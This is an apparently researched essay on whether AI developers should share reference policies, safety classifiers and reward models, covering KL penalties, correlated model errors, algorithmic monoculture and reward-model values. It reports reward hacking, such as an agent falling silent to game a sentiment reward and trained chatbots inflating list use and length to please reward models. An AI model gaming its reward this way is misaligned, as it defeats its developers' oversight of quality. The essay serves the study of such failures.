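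Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight base model. A trained agent played a teacher in a chat, and Mixtral played the student. The agent earned more reward when a small sentiment classifier rated the student's replies as more positive. Mixtral was also the reference policy, and the team limited the agent's KL divergence from it to 10 or 20 nats per 256-token conversation. They used a hard limit because an ordinary penalty had either stopped the agent from learning or become too small to matter once the agent found a high-reward strategy.

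When allowed to diverge from Mixtral by 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies were scored as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came at the start, because once a transcript contains several empty turns, Mixtral itself predicts more of them. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less consistently. Ten nats corresponds to odds of about 1 in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps responding to a student with silence. GPT-3.5-turbo, used as a judge, rated the untrained model's transcripts above the 20-nat agent's 88.7% of the time.

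When conversations were longer but the total budget was the same, empty replies were about as frequent with 10 nats and more frequent with 20. A low average per token is therefore misleading, and developers should monitor the total. The experiment supports the claim that training can redirect an imitator into simple, inhuman behaviour within a small budget. It does not show whether the most rewarding policies are usually simple, and the theorem's more pessimistic conclusion depends on this. The teacher's empty replies are also far from catastrophic.

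Auditing weakens the argument somewhat. If auditors have examined what the reference policy does, the trained model only has to stay close to the reference, and the gap between the imitation and the people no longer matters. But the audit would have to rule out extremely rare behaviour. If auditors sampled a million responses to some type of prompt and found no example of a given harm, its true rate could still be about 3 in a million. A trained model could then make that harm certain by moving 12.7 nats from the reference, well within the larger budget in the experiment. Auditors would need about 1.5 billion samples without the harm to be confident that this would take more than 20 nats.

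### Replies and alternatives

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the reference. Their pessimistic imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. If the set includes a correct model, the imitator never rates an action as more likely than the people do, so an agent that stays close to the imitator is guaranteed to stay close to the people. The imitator's probabilities add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks for help. Nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently. Several independently trained reference policies could serve as a crude version, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to rely on an ensemble where a catastrophe is possible.

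In the LessWrong thread *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objected that such a plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what they couldn't do themselves. Another replied that if people can extend past rewards to a new situation, they can probably extend their sense of normal behaviour to it too. The first answered that rewards extend further. A person can sensibly reward a cure for malaria even if they would not have taken some of the steps towards it. This seems right, and it is a problem for any reference policy. Always solving a problem that the reference solves once in 1,000 attempts incurs a penalty of 6.9 nats, the same as for the harmful action.

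Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, had already proposed replacing the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - 1\right]$$

Always taking an action that the reference takes once in 1,000 times gives a value of 999. If the reference takes it once in a million times, the value is 999,999, whereas the KL divergence merely doubles to 13.8 nats. One unit of chi-squared is not equivalent to one nat, but the two limits respond very differently when the reference becomes safer:

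| Reference's rate of harm | Highest rate within 1 nat of KL | Highest rate within a chi-squared of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 22% | 3.3% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% |

Under the KL limit, making the reference a thousand times safer only about halves the harm that training could introduce. Under the chi-squared limit, the same improvement reduces that harm about thirtyfold, so auditing and improving the reference would be much more worthwhile.

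Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a guarantee about quality. Let $r$ be the correlation between the proxy reward used in training and the true reward, measured on the reference policy's behaviour. With both rewards in standard deviations, the true gain is at least

$$\frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

If $r$ is 0.9 and the chi-squared divergence is 4, true quality must have improved once the proxy has risen by more than 0.87 standard deviations. The weak point is $r$, because a developer would have to estimate it from samples, which would probably not include a harm that the reference almost never produces.

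The guarantee applies to the situations an agent reaches as well as the actions it takes. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference's actions but led to very unhealthy glucose levels. A KL penalty on actions alone gave a true reward of −73.4, slightly worse than the reference's −72.6. Penalising situations and actions together raised the reward to −48.9, and switching from KL to chi-squared raised it only a little more, to −47.6. For agents, what the penalty covers may therefore matter more than which divergence it uses.

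For a chatbot that gives a single response, the two kinds of coverage are the same. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model against a small reward model and used a larger one as the true reward. The true reward fell from 16.37 to 9.16 without a penalty, but rose to 16.81 with a KL penalty and 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty. The KL penalty clearly prevented a collapse in ordinary quality, and the chi-squared penalty was barely better. None of these experiments tested a shared reference or measured rare, severe harms.

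### Getting different models to use one reference

Developers would also have to be able to compute a better divergence. The usual calculation compares the two models' probabilities for the same tokens, and Lambert's example code passes one sequence of tokens to both. But developers split text into tokens differently, so a word that is one token for the policy model may be three for the reference. A developer could convert each response to text, split it again with the reference's tokenizer, and compare the probabilities of whole responses, but the penalty would then no longer show which tokens differed from the reference. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on an open-weight model, also warns that converting to text and back can shift token boundaries, whitespace and the point where a response is cut off, so rewards end up attached to the wrong tokens. That warning concerns a model's own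 output, and two unrelated models would probably match less well. A classifier avoids these problems because it can process text from any model.

A reference weaker than the policy model creates a deeper conflict between capability and safety. If the reference solves a difficult problem once in a million attempts, a model that always solves it must diverge from the reference by at least 13.8 nats on that problem. A penalty loose enough to allow this would also allow a model to always produce a harmful response that the reference produces once in a million attempts. The further developers' models advance beyond a shared reference, the looser the penalty has to be.

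A strong penalty for moving away from the reference can also preserve the reference's flaws. In *Safety Instincts*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models to resist jailbreaks by rewarding confident responses, which were mostly refusals. The reference was the model before this training. With a weak penalty, a Llama model resisted 99.7% of attacks but lost 5.6 points on a reasoning benchmark. With a penalty 100 times as strong, it resisted only 93.6%. With a penalty in between, it resisted 99.1% and kept its abilities. A penalty can therefore be useful here, but the best strength depends on how safe and capable the reference already is.

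Keeping the reference fixed may even prevent a model from learning. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) construct a toy problem on which the starting model needs at most about six attempts, on average, to find the best response. During basic reinforcement learning, the average reward rises steadily, but the probability of the best response falls almost to zero and progress stalls for an extremely long time. A KL penalty for moving away from the starting model doesn't help, because any penalty weak enough to allow a near-perfect policy is also too weak to prevent the collapse. This is a worst case, so it doesn't show how often real training stalls this way.

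Huang and colleagues analyse a remedy that keeps the penalty strong but regularly replaces the reference with the latest version of the model. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) similarly uses a moving average of the model as its anchor. Both approaches give up the purpose of a shared reference, which is to keep trained models close to safe behaviour. In the earlier example with $\beta$ at 2, if the reward mistakenly favours the harmful action by 1, training against a fixed reference raises that action's rate from 0.1% to 0.73% and no further. Five rounds of training, each with a new reference, raise it to about 96%.

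A shared reference also has no role in recipes without the penalty, such as those of the GLM and Kimi models mentioned earlier. GLM-5's developers removed the penalty from the reasoning stage "to accelerate RL improvement". In TMax, a recipe for agents that Lambert helped to develop, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final version omitted it. According to Lambert, developers of such agents now worry less about drift from the starting model than about mismatches between the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them.

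Some recent results favour keeping the KL penalty. When ReToolSQL's developers trained a Gemma model without it, the variety of the model's outputs fell sharply within 40 steps and its accuracy soon stopped improving. A small penalty that faded to zero after 80 steps kept accuracy rising for longer. *GUI-Libra* (2026), which trains models to operate graphical interfaces, reports that a KL penalty steadied training and made offline tests better predictors of success on real tasks. However, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a weak penalty can still leave a model producing only a few distinct answers. In all these cases the purpose is stable training, and a public reference model would add nothing because a developer's own starting model already serves that purpose well.

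Anchors can also take other forms. GLM-5's last training stage used the model's own earlier checkpoints as teachers to restore skills that had weakened since those checkpoints. The method in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* pulls the model's weights back towards their starting values instead of comparing outputs. It made a small reasoning model safer while largely preserving its mathematical ability. Other developers could share that anchor only if they started from the same model.

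### Compared with a common classifier

For leading developers, a shared reference policy looks much less workable than a shared classifier. A classifier can be small, and its owner can publish it without giving away a product. A reference policy would have to be nearly as capable as the models it constrains, so its owner would be giving competitors a finished assistant, and would have to release a new one whenever the best models improved.

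A shared reference policy is more practical for smaller developers who build on the same open-weight model. They already share a tokeniser and a starting point, and a penalty for moving away from the reference could stop them from accidentally undoing much of the original safety training. They could apply it only to safety prompts, much as Reflection used a safety-trained specialist when merging Beam, so that it would interfere less with learning new skills. The penalty would also complement a shared classifier. A response that exploits one of the classifier's blind spots gets full reward from the classifier, but the penalty would still count against it if the reference would rarely have written it.

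## Do models that share a component fail together?

Suppose ten developers each use a classifier that misses 5% of harmful cases. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one developer misses a given harmful case is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%, and the chance that all ten miss it is $0.05^{10}$, or about one in ten trillion. If all ten use the same classifier, both chances are 5%. The average number of misses per harmful case is 0.5 either way, so sharing changes only whether the developers miss the same cases.

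Sharing a component therefore helps when a single failure is enough to cause harm. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon can ask all ten chatbots and needs only one to answer. Ten separate classifiers let 40% of such requests through on at least one chatbot, while a shared classifier lets through 5%.

Sharing a component does harm when a second, different check would have caught the failure. A scam email written with one developer's model may still have to pass a mail provider's filter and a bank's fraud screen. If all three rely on the same classifier, an email that gets past the first gets past the others. A shared classifier also repeats mistaken refusals. If one chatbot refuses to answer a nurse's question about overdoses, the nurse can normally ask another, but chatbots that share a classifier all refuse.

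The example treats harmful cases as random draws, which makes the shared classifier look safer than it is. An attacker who finds one phrasing that the classifier misses can use it against all ten developers. The example also assumes that developers use the classifier as a filter on finished products. If they used it only in training, their models wouldn't fail on exactly the same cases, because they would start from different models and give the classifier's score different weights.

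### How a more accurate tool can make things worse

A developer whose own classifier misses 5% of cases has good reason to switch to a shared one that misses 4%. If ten such developers all switch, the share of cases that every one of them misses rises from almost nothing to 4%. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, found a similar conflict between individual and collective interests in hiring.

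In their model, two firms each hire one person, in random order, and each takes the best remaining applicant on its list. A firm can rank the applicants itself or use a public algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same list. Suppose there are three applicants, one good and two useless. Each firm's own ranking puts the good one first 60% of the time, and the algorithm does so 70% of the time. When a ranking gets the first place wrong, the good applicant is equally likely to be second or third. A firm's chance of hiring the good applicant is then:

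| | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 44% | 40.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it, and each ends up with 42.5% instead of 44%. If the algorithm's first choice is wrong, the second firm has to pick from the same flawed list, whereas with separate rankings it would choose from an independent one.

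Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen however accurate the firms' own rankings are, provided two conditions hold. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice must on average be better than its second. Second, a firm must do better when its rival ranks less accurately. The result is a version of Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes every driver's journey slower.

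The loss in the example is small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a tight bound on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. The result also depends on rivalry, since two firms can't hire the same person, but two developers can refuse the same harmful request. The value of the fresh look still applies to safety classifiers.

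### The component-sharing hypothesis

Companies rarely run identical systems, but they often build different systems from the same parts. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed the component-sharing hypothesis, which holds that systems with common components will more often fail the same people. They measured this by comparing how often every system fails the same person with how often that would happen by chance:

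$$H = \frac{\Pr(\text{all systems fail})}{\Pr(\text{system 1 fails}) \times \cdots \times \Pr(\text{system } k \text{ fails})}$$

An $H$ of 1 means the systems fail together as often as independent systems would. For two developers who share a classifier with a 5% miss rate, $H$ is $0.05/0.0025 = 20$.

The first experiments tested the effect of sharing training data. In one example, the team used US census records to train separate models to predict whether a person had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line, and whether they had health insurance. All three models learned from the same people's records in one version, while in the other each learned from different people in the same survey. Across three datasets and four types of model, sharing records generally produced more joint failures, though not in every case. The error rates were almost identical in both versions,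 so ordinary accuracy tests would not have revealed the difference. Comparing racial groups also revealed little, because the joint failures fell on particular individuals.

Sharing a foundation model, a large pretrained model that developers adapt to many tasks, gave less consistent results. On photographs of celebrities, models that started from the public image model CLIP failed together less often than models trained from scratch on those photographs. The team suspected that CLIP's much broader training data kept the models from learning the quirks of one small dataset. On text, models failed together most often when developers left the foundation model unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top. But models adapted with a method that left 99.92% of the foundation model's parameters unchanged failed together about as often as models with all their parameters retrained.

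The evidence therefore supports the hypothesis fairly well for shared data but only partly for shared models. Bommasani and colleagues didn't test a shared reward, which differs from both because it steers training without becoming part of the finished model.

### Models built separately also err alike

The ten-developer example assumed that separate classifiers make independent errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how far separately built models meet that assumption. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong.

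| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Helm | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |

When two models on the Hugging Face leaderboard both missed a question, they gave the same wrong answer about 7 percentage points more often if they came from the same company and about 8 points more often if they shared a base architecture. Even after accounting for such links, more accurate models gave the same wrong answer more often, so models may be converging as they improve. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although neither company has publicly described a connection between them.

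These percentages measure how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. A safety classifier usually has only two labels, so two classifiers that get the same case wrong always agree. A third experiment is more relevant to safety. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, then simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews, and if all used one model, 75% would get none. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Using different models therefore prevented most of the exclusion that a single model would cause, but still excluded many more applicants than independent judgments would have.

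The same study tested how models judge other models' answers. Each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. The effect was larger for models from the judge's own company. A developer who uses a held-out evaluator related to the shared anchor should expect inflated results for the same reason.

Later studies report similar patterns. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *Hidden Clones* (2026) examined 17 models that answer questions about images. Their errors had a correlation of 0.67 within model families and 0.53 between families, and the study estimated that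 the 17 models carried about as much information as three independent voters.

Some of these correlations are weak evidence that models share biases. For example, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro when they forecast 568 events. But it defined error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two people who picked random numbers between 40% and 60% would also have highly correlated errors, with a correlation close to 1.

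### How much agreement is too much?

Models can also fail together because some questions are harder for both of them. Suppose two models each get 20% of questions wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 4% of questions. Now suppose that neither model ever misses the easier half of the questions, and that each gets 40% of the harder half wrong, independently of the other. Both are then wrong on 8% of all questions, twice the rate predicted by the first calculation, although the models are unconnected.

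Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards. (Garg also co-wrote the study by Kim and colleagues.) They used a method from educational testing to estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty, then checked how much agreement remained after accounting for both. Adding difficulty to the baseline greatly reduced the excess agreement, and some pairs that had looked strongly correlated now agreed slightly less than expected.

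This isn't conclusive, because the method estimates difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions in it look hard, so shared weaknesses are hardest to detect when all the models have them. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the method found almost no excess agreement, which is implausible for models from a single company. As they added other companies' models, OpenAI's models began to look correlated. A test on income predictions gave the same result for 40 random forests, a simple type of model.

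They also prove that for any pattern of agreement, some baseline is flexible enough to explain all of it. They recommend that researchers use a varied set of models, decide in advance which causes of agreement the baseline should include, and check whether the result survives other reasonable baselines. They think the Hugging Face data contains some monoculture, because its models cluster by who built them and what they were built from. They can't tell whether the same is true of HELM, whose models are less varied.

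Ten chatbots might all miss a case because they share a classifier or because the case is hard. The cause makes no difference to the public, but it matters a great deal to a group of developers deciding whether to share a classifier. If the case is hard, ten separate classifiers would have missed it too, so sharing adds no harm.

### Reward models with a common base

Experimenters can avoid the baseline problem by building the models themselves and varying one thing at a time. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) did this for reward models in *Helping or Herding?*. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five versions of Google's T5 language model that differed only in random seed, which set each version's starting weights and the sample of text it was trained on. For each task, they then fine-tuned five reward models from each version on the same data, giving 25 reward models per size.

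On ordinary test data, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, they picked the better of two summaries 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Their scores diverged once the team optimised against them. When one reward model chose the best of many responses, others with the same pretraining also overrated its choice. Those with different pretraining scored it significantly lower, and the gap remained at larger sizes. Given 16 responses, two reward models with different pretraining picked different winners more than half the time.

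A developer who fine-tunes a private reward model from a popular base therefore hasn't built a fully independent one. If the shared reward model comes from the same base, the private one will probably approve some of the responses that exploit it. This limits the variety among today's public reward models, many of which descend from Llama. (Base models also pass on values, which the next section covers.)

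Shared training data can have a similar effect on safety classifiers. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found the same shortcut in six families of guard models, though it was much weaker in those whose makers built their training data differently.

### The case for monoculture

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose. They reply to three objections, mainly in the context of hiring. Raghavan also co-wrote the paper with the two-firm result.

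The most common objection to a shared algorithm is that it shuts the same people out everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan answer that if 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will not get one, whether or not the firms share an algorithm. Critics might respond that a single algorithm is more likely than 90 separate ones to rank some group last. But with separate algorithms, people can miss out without being last on any firm's list. For example, someone every firm ranks second gets no job if each firm has a different first choice. Hedden and Raghavan add that a single algorithm makes discrimination easier to find and correct.

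Their main reply doesn't apply to safety classifiers, because it assumes a fixed number of jobs. They accept that if firms hired everyone above a fixed score, separate algorithms would let more people in, but they set that case aside because it would mean more jobs. A safety classifier does use a fixed threshold, and nobody rations a chatbot's answers, so ten chatbots can all refuse the same nurse. The point about correction does apply well to classifiers. Once someone notices the mistake, one update to the shared classifier can fix it for every developer who installs the update.

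The second objection concerns agency. One worry is that people can't improve their chances if a single algorithm scores them once and for all. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a decent algorithm would respond to things people can change, such as education. The opposite worry is that a single algorithm makes gaming more worthwhile. They reply that applicants facing many algorithms can still pick one firm and game its algorithm, and that averaging the algorithms into one would discourage gaming more. This reply is stronger for attacks on chatbots than for hiring, because an attacker needs only one developer's model to comply and can choose the weakest.

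Hedden and Raghavan concede more to the third objection, which is that a monoculture wastes information. Many independent algorithms will usually hire better people than one algorithm of equal quality. But real algorithms make correlated errors, which shrinks the advantage. Firms can also choose whether to use the shared algorithm. Hedden and Raghavan cite a proof that such choices lose at most half of the achievable welfare, and usually much less.

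A monoculture can also combine separate algorithms into one. Hedden and Raghavan simulated firms hiring from 1,000 candidates. The firms hired the best people when they all used the average of their separate estimates. They did slightly worse when each used its own estimate, and worse still when they all shared a single estimate. It is unclear whether competing firms would pool their algorithms, since someone would have to collect all the data and maintain all the models.

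They think the most compelling version of the third objection is about exploration. Suppose 1,000 people take turns choosing between two options, and each picks whichever has worked better so far. If the better option does badly at first by chance, people may stop trying it and never learn that it was better. In simulations, this happened less often when the people were in groups that couldn't see one another's results, and having more groups worked better than having fewer.

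A shared reward model could cause the same problem. If it wrongly gives low scores to some kind of answer, such as frank advice about drug safety, such answers become rare in every developer's model, and nobody learns that users would have benefited from them. The organisation that maintains the reward model could collect human ratings of low-scoring answers. But Hedden and Raghavan doubt that platforms will explore enough, because exploring means giving some of today's users a worse result to learn what works.

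### What a shared anchor would add

These findings suggest a change to the opening example. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, two other public classifiers each shared about half of Jev's misses. Suppose, then, that half of each developer's 5% of misses are cases that everyone misses, and the rest are independent:

| | At least one developer misses | All ten miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 40% | Almost never |
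| Half of misses in common | 25% | 2.5% |
| One shared classifier | 5% | 5% |

In this version, sharing doubles the rate at which all ten developers fail together, from 2.5% to 5%. With independent misses, all ten would almost never fail together without sharing. Sharing still reduces the rate at which at least one fails, from 25% to 5%. The 2.5% is probably too high, because two classifiers that share half their misses don't necessarily share the same half with the other eight. If it is too high, sharing adds more joint failures than the table shows.

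At the table's break-even point, a shared classifier would miss only 2.5% of cases, and even joint failures would be no more common than with separate classifiers. Whether developers should share therefore depends partly on how much cooperation would improve the classifier.

Pooling data could make models considerably less likely to fail together. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) asked whether a single dataset can yield several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same case. They distinguish errors caused by randomness in training from errors caused by gaps in the data. Retraining with fresh randomness can help with the first kind but not the second, because if the data contains no examples from some rare group, every model may fail on that group. In the worst case they analyse, reducing the chance of such a shared failure to $\gamma$ requires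 a multiple of the original data that grows with $\log(1/\gamma)$.

Suppose one kind of attack makes up one in 1,000 examples, and each of ten developers has 1,000 examples. The chance that a given developer has no example of the attack is about 37%, and the chance that at least one of the ten has none is 99%. If they pool their 10,000 examples, the chance that the attack is missing falls to about 1 in 22,000, the same as the chance that all ten separate datasets lack it. For gaps of this kind, pooling makes isolated failures far rarer without making joint failures more common, at least if one example is enough to learn from. This benefit is lost if every developer's annotators overlook the same attack, or if developers share one company's data instead of combining their own.

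The effect on finished models also depends on how much developers leave to the shared component. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied 61,565 programs that people submitted to online machine-learning contests. After AI coding assistants spread, the programs became more alike in wording, but Burtch found no evidence that the contestants' approaches converged. By May 2026, 91.9% of the programs that set a random seed used 42. Burtch attributes this pattern to contestants choosing the approach themselves and leaving details such as the seed to the assistant. If developers write their own safety policies and use a shared reward model only for general quality, as Apertus's developers did, their models should likewise converge mainly on general quality.

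All of this evidence is indirect. Nobody appears to have taken models from several companies and compared how often they fail together when trained on one shared reward versus separate rewards.

### Would several anchors help?

Developers could share several reward models built on different pretrained models and average their scores. Eisenstein and colleagues tested groups of five reward models on a summarisation task, using each group to choose among candidate summaries. A larger reward model, which played no part in the choice, then compared the chosen summaries with the original model's. It scored the chosen summary higher 85.3% of the time when a single reward model chose, 87.3% for five with the same pretraining, and 90% for five with different pretraining. The improvement over a single reward model was therefore more than twice as large when the five had different pretraining.

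All five reward models could still make the same mistakes. A chatbot trained against the group with different pretraining came to write about half of its answers as lists, although only 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists. Summaries doubled in length. On another task, training for factual accuracy produced short summaries that left out numbers. Each reward model had learned to associate such features with good answers, and all of them applied that association far too broadly.

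Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for how much averaging can help. If $J$ judges make equally large errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, their average is as accurate as that of

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. With the correlation of 0.53 that *Hidden Clones* reports between families, five judges are worth 1.6 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 1.9. With the correlation of 0.67 within a family, five are worth 1.4. (Those correlations come from questions about images, so reward models may differ.)

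More optimisation can cancel this gain. Afrin and Shihab prove an upper limit on how far the judges overrate the best-scoring of $K$ responses, which grows with $\sqrt{\log K / J_{\text{eff}}}$. The limit is the same for one judge choosing among 16 responses as for the group worth 1.6 judges choosing among about 85.

Disagreement between the judges doesn't reveal the errors they share. If all five overrate long answers by one point, their scores are the same as they would be if long answers really were one point better. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can distinguish these cases, so developers need an outside measure of quality. That measure has errors too, so Afrin and Shihab suggest combining two that work differently, such as a program that checks answers and a separate judge.

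*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reaches a matching result about training. As more reward models are added to a group, the trained model approaches the best achievable model if the reward models' errors average out, but approaches a biased model if they share a bias. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) averaged the judgments of models from four different families in an experiment on school mathematics problems. The reward rose more smoothly than with one judge, but after long training it kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

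Developers could instead combine safety classifiers by blocking whatever any of them flags. With ten independent classifiers that each miss 5% of harmful requests, almost nothing harmful would get through. But if each also wrongly flagged 5% of harmless requests, the group would block about 40% of harmless requests.

Building anchors on different base models also has a drawback. Malik and colleagues found that reward models often failed to improve a model from a different lineage, so some members of a mixed group might give a particular developer poor training signals. It would be cheaper for developers to train on one shared reward model and check the results with a second, built on a different base and trained on different data. People would still review a sample of the answers that both models approve.

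## Whose values does a shared model carry, and can an audit show them?

Developers who share a reward model also share its judgments about what makes an answer good, including some that nobody chose, because a reward model keeps some of the preferences its base model picked up in pretraining. Safety classifiers are usually meant to follow a written policy, so their values are easier to see, but these policies conflict with one another, and a classifier may not follow its own policy closely.

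### Scoring every one-word answer

A reward model will score any response, so an auditor can ask a question that calls for one word and score every token in the model's vocabulary as the answer. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) introduced this method, called exhaustive token search. The team asked ten open reward models "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and ranked the tokens by score. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens in models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 in those built on Gemma. Because the search covers every token, the top and bottom of each ranking are exact. Llama 3 has about 16 billion possible two-token answers, so for longer answers the team used a search algorithm that finds extreme responses but may miss the most extreme ones.

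The lists differed in ways an accuracy benchmark would not show. One developer's Gemma-based reward model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, while the same developer's Llama-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to code fragments. Both put words for minority groups near the bottom, such as "blacks" in one list and "homosexuals" in the other.

A low score there might only mean that the word is a strange answer to the question. To check, the team used EloEverything, a website where visitors pick which of two things they rank higher. "Black people" ranked about 203rd of some 7,500 items among visitors, but 6,591st on average among the reward models. The team suspects that training for harmlessness caused this, because such terms appear unusually often in the responses that annotators reject. The site's visitors are not a representative sample, but that alone is unlikely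 to explain a gap of more than 6,000 places.

The ten reward models also differed considerably from one another. On average, two of them put a random pair of EloEverything items in the same order about 78% of the time, while a reward model and the human ranking agreed on the order about 65% of the time.

### "Love" and "freedom"

In their follow-up, Christian and colleagues asked how much of this disagreement comes from the base model. They used 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst, and scored words from dictionaries that psychologists compiled to measure values. One dictionary separates agency, which concerns individual goals ("freedom", "success"), from communion, which concerns relationships ("love", "family").

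For questions about the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words such as "freedom" higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based ones ranked communion words such as "love" higher. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing, as it should if the scores reflect values. The difference is one of degree, because communion words outnumbered agency words among the ten top-scoring words in both groups. On average, the top ten included five communion words and no agency words in Gemma-based models, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words in Llama-based ones.

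Results from a second dictionary, of moral terms, were less clear. Llama-based reward models ranked words about authority higher as answers to both the "best" and "worst" questions. Gemma-based models did the same with words about loyalty and sanctity. An auditor who asked only the "best" question could easily have mistaken this for a moral preference.

The difference between "love" and "freedom" was already there in the base models. The formula for the trained policy can be rearranged to treat any model $\pi_2$ as if someone had trained it from another model $\pi_1$ with the reward

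$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt. If $\pi_1$ is Gemma and $\pi_2$ is Llama, the highest rewards go to words that Llama is much more likely to produce. The raw ratio is dominated by junk tokens that neither model would ever write, so the team weighted it by the average of the two probabilities. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap mostly grew with size. The smaller models showed the same preference for agency or communion before any instruction tuning, so it came from pretraining.

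### How much data it takes to remove

The team then trained its own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using the same settings and data for both. On a Skywork dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then stayed about the same.

The team also tested a second dataset at four sizes between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons. More data helped overcome the difference between Llama and Gemma, but doing so appeared to take about 100,000 comparisons or more. The choice of dataset mattered little.

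Other base models may need many more comparisons. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more strongly than the one built on Gemma, and its gap with the Llama version remained after 106,000 comparisons. Two reward models from another group, one based on Llama and one on Gemma, still differed strikingly after more than 630,000. That group's training method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to write text, which may also preserve its values.

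Skywork's newer reward model learned from 26 million comparisons, about 40 times as many as the largest of these, so it may have inherited less from its base model. Neither paper tested it. The publisher of a shared reward model could find out how much it inherited by training a second version on a different base model and comparing the two lists.

### From scores to behaviour

Neither paper used these reward models to train an assistant. The follow-up argues that the highest-scoring words will show up most in the trained model, but the original paper says it is unclear how the biases interact with the starting model and the KL penalty.

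The formula for the trained policy gives a rough estimate of how much a reward model's preferences change a policy model's answers. One of the Llama-based reward models scores "Freedom" 3.27 and "Love" 2.67. If $\beta$ is 2, training multiplies the odds of answering "Freedom" instead of "Love" by $e^{2 \times 0.60} \approx 3.3$. A policy model that initially gave the two answers equally often would then choose "Freedom" 77% of the time. One that initially chose "Love" 95% of the time would still choose it 85% of the time. Developers who shared this reward model would therefore all shift their policy models toward "Freedom", but the trained models might still differ widely because the policy models have inherited values too.

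One-word answers are also very different from the answers assistants give. A reward model's score for "freedom" is weak evidence of how it would score two pages of advice on leaving a marriage. The searches for longer answers found similar patterns, but many of the results were ungrammatical strings that no assistant would write.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) came closer to ordinary use by having seven reward models score the answer options in opinion surveys. It converted the scores into probabilities and compared these with the answers of 60 groups of Americans on 493 questions. The overall match with people's answers depended mostly on the reward model. But when groups were ranked by how well they matched, the order was largely similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The best-matched groups included people from the American South and people with less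 formal education.

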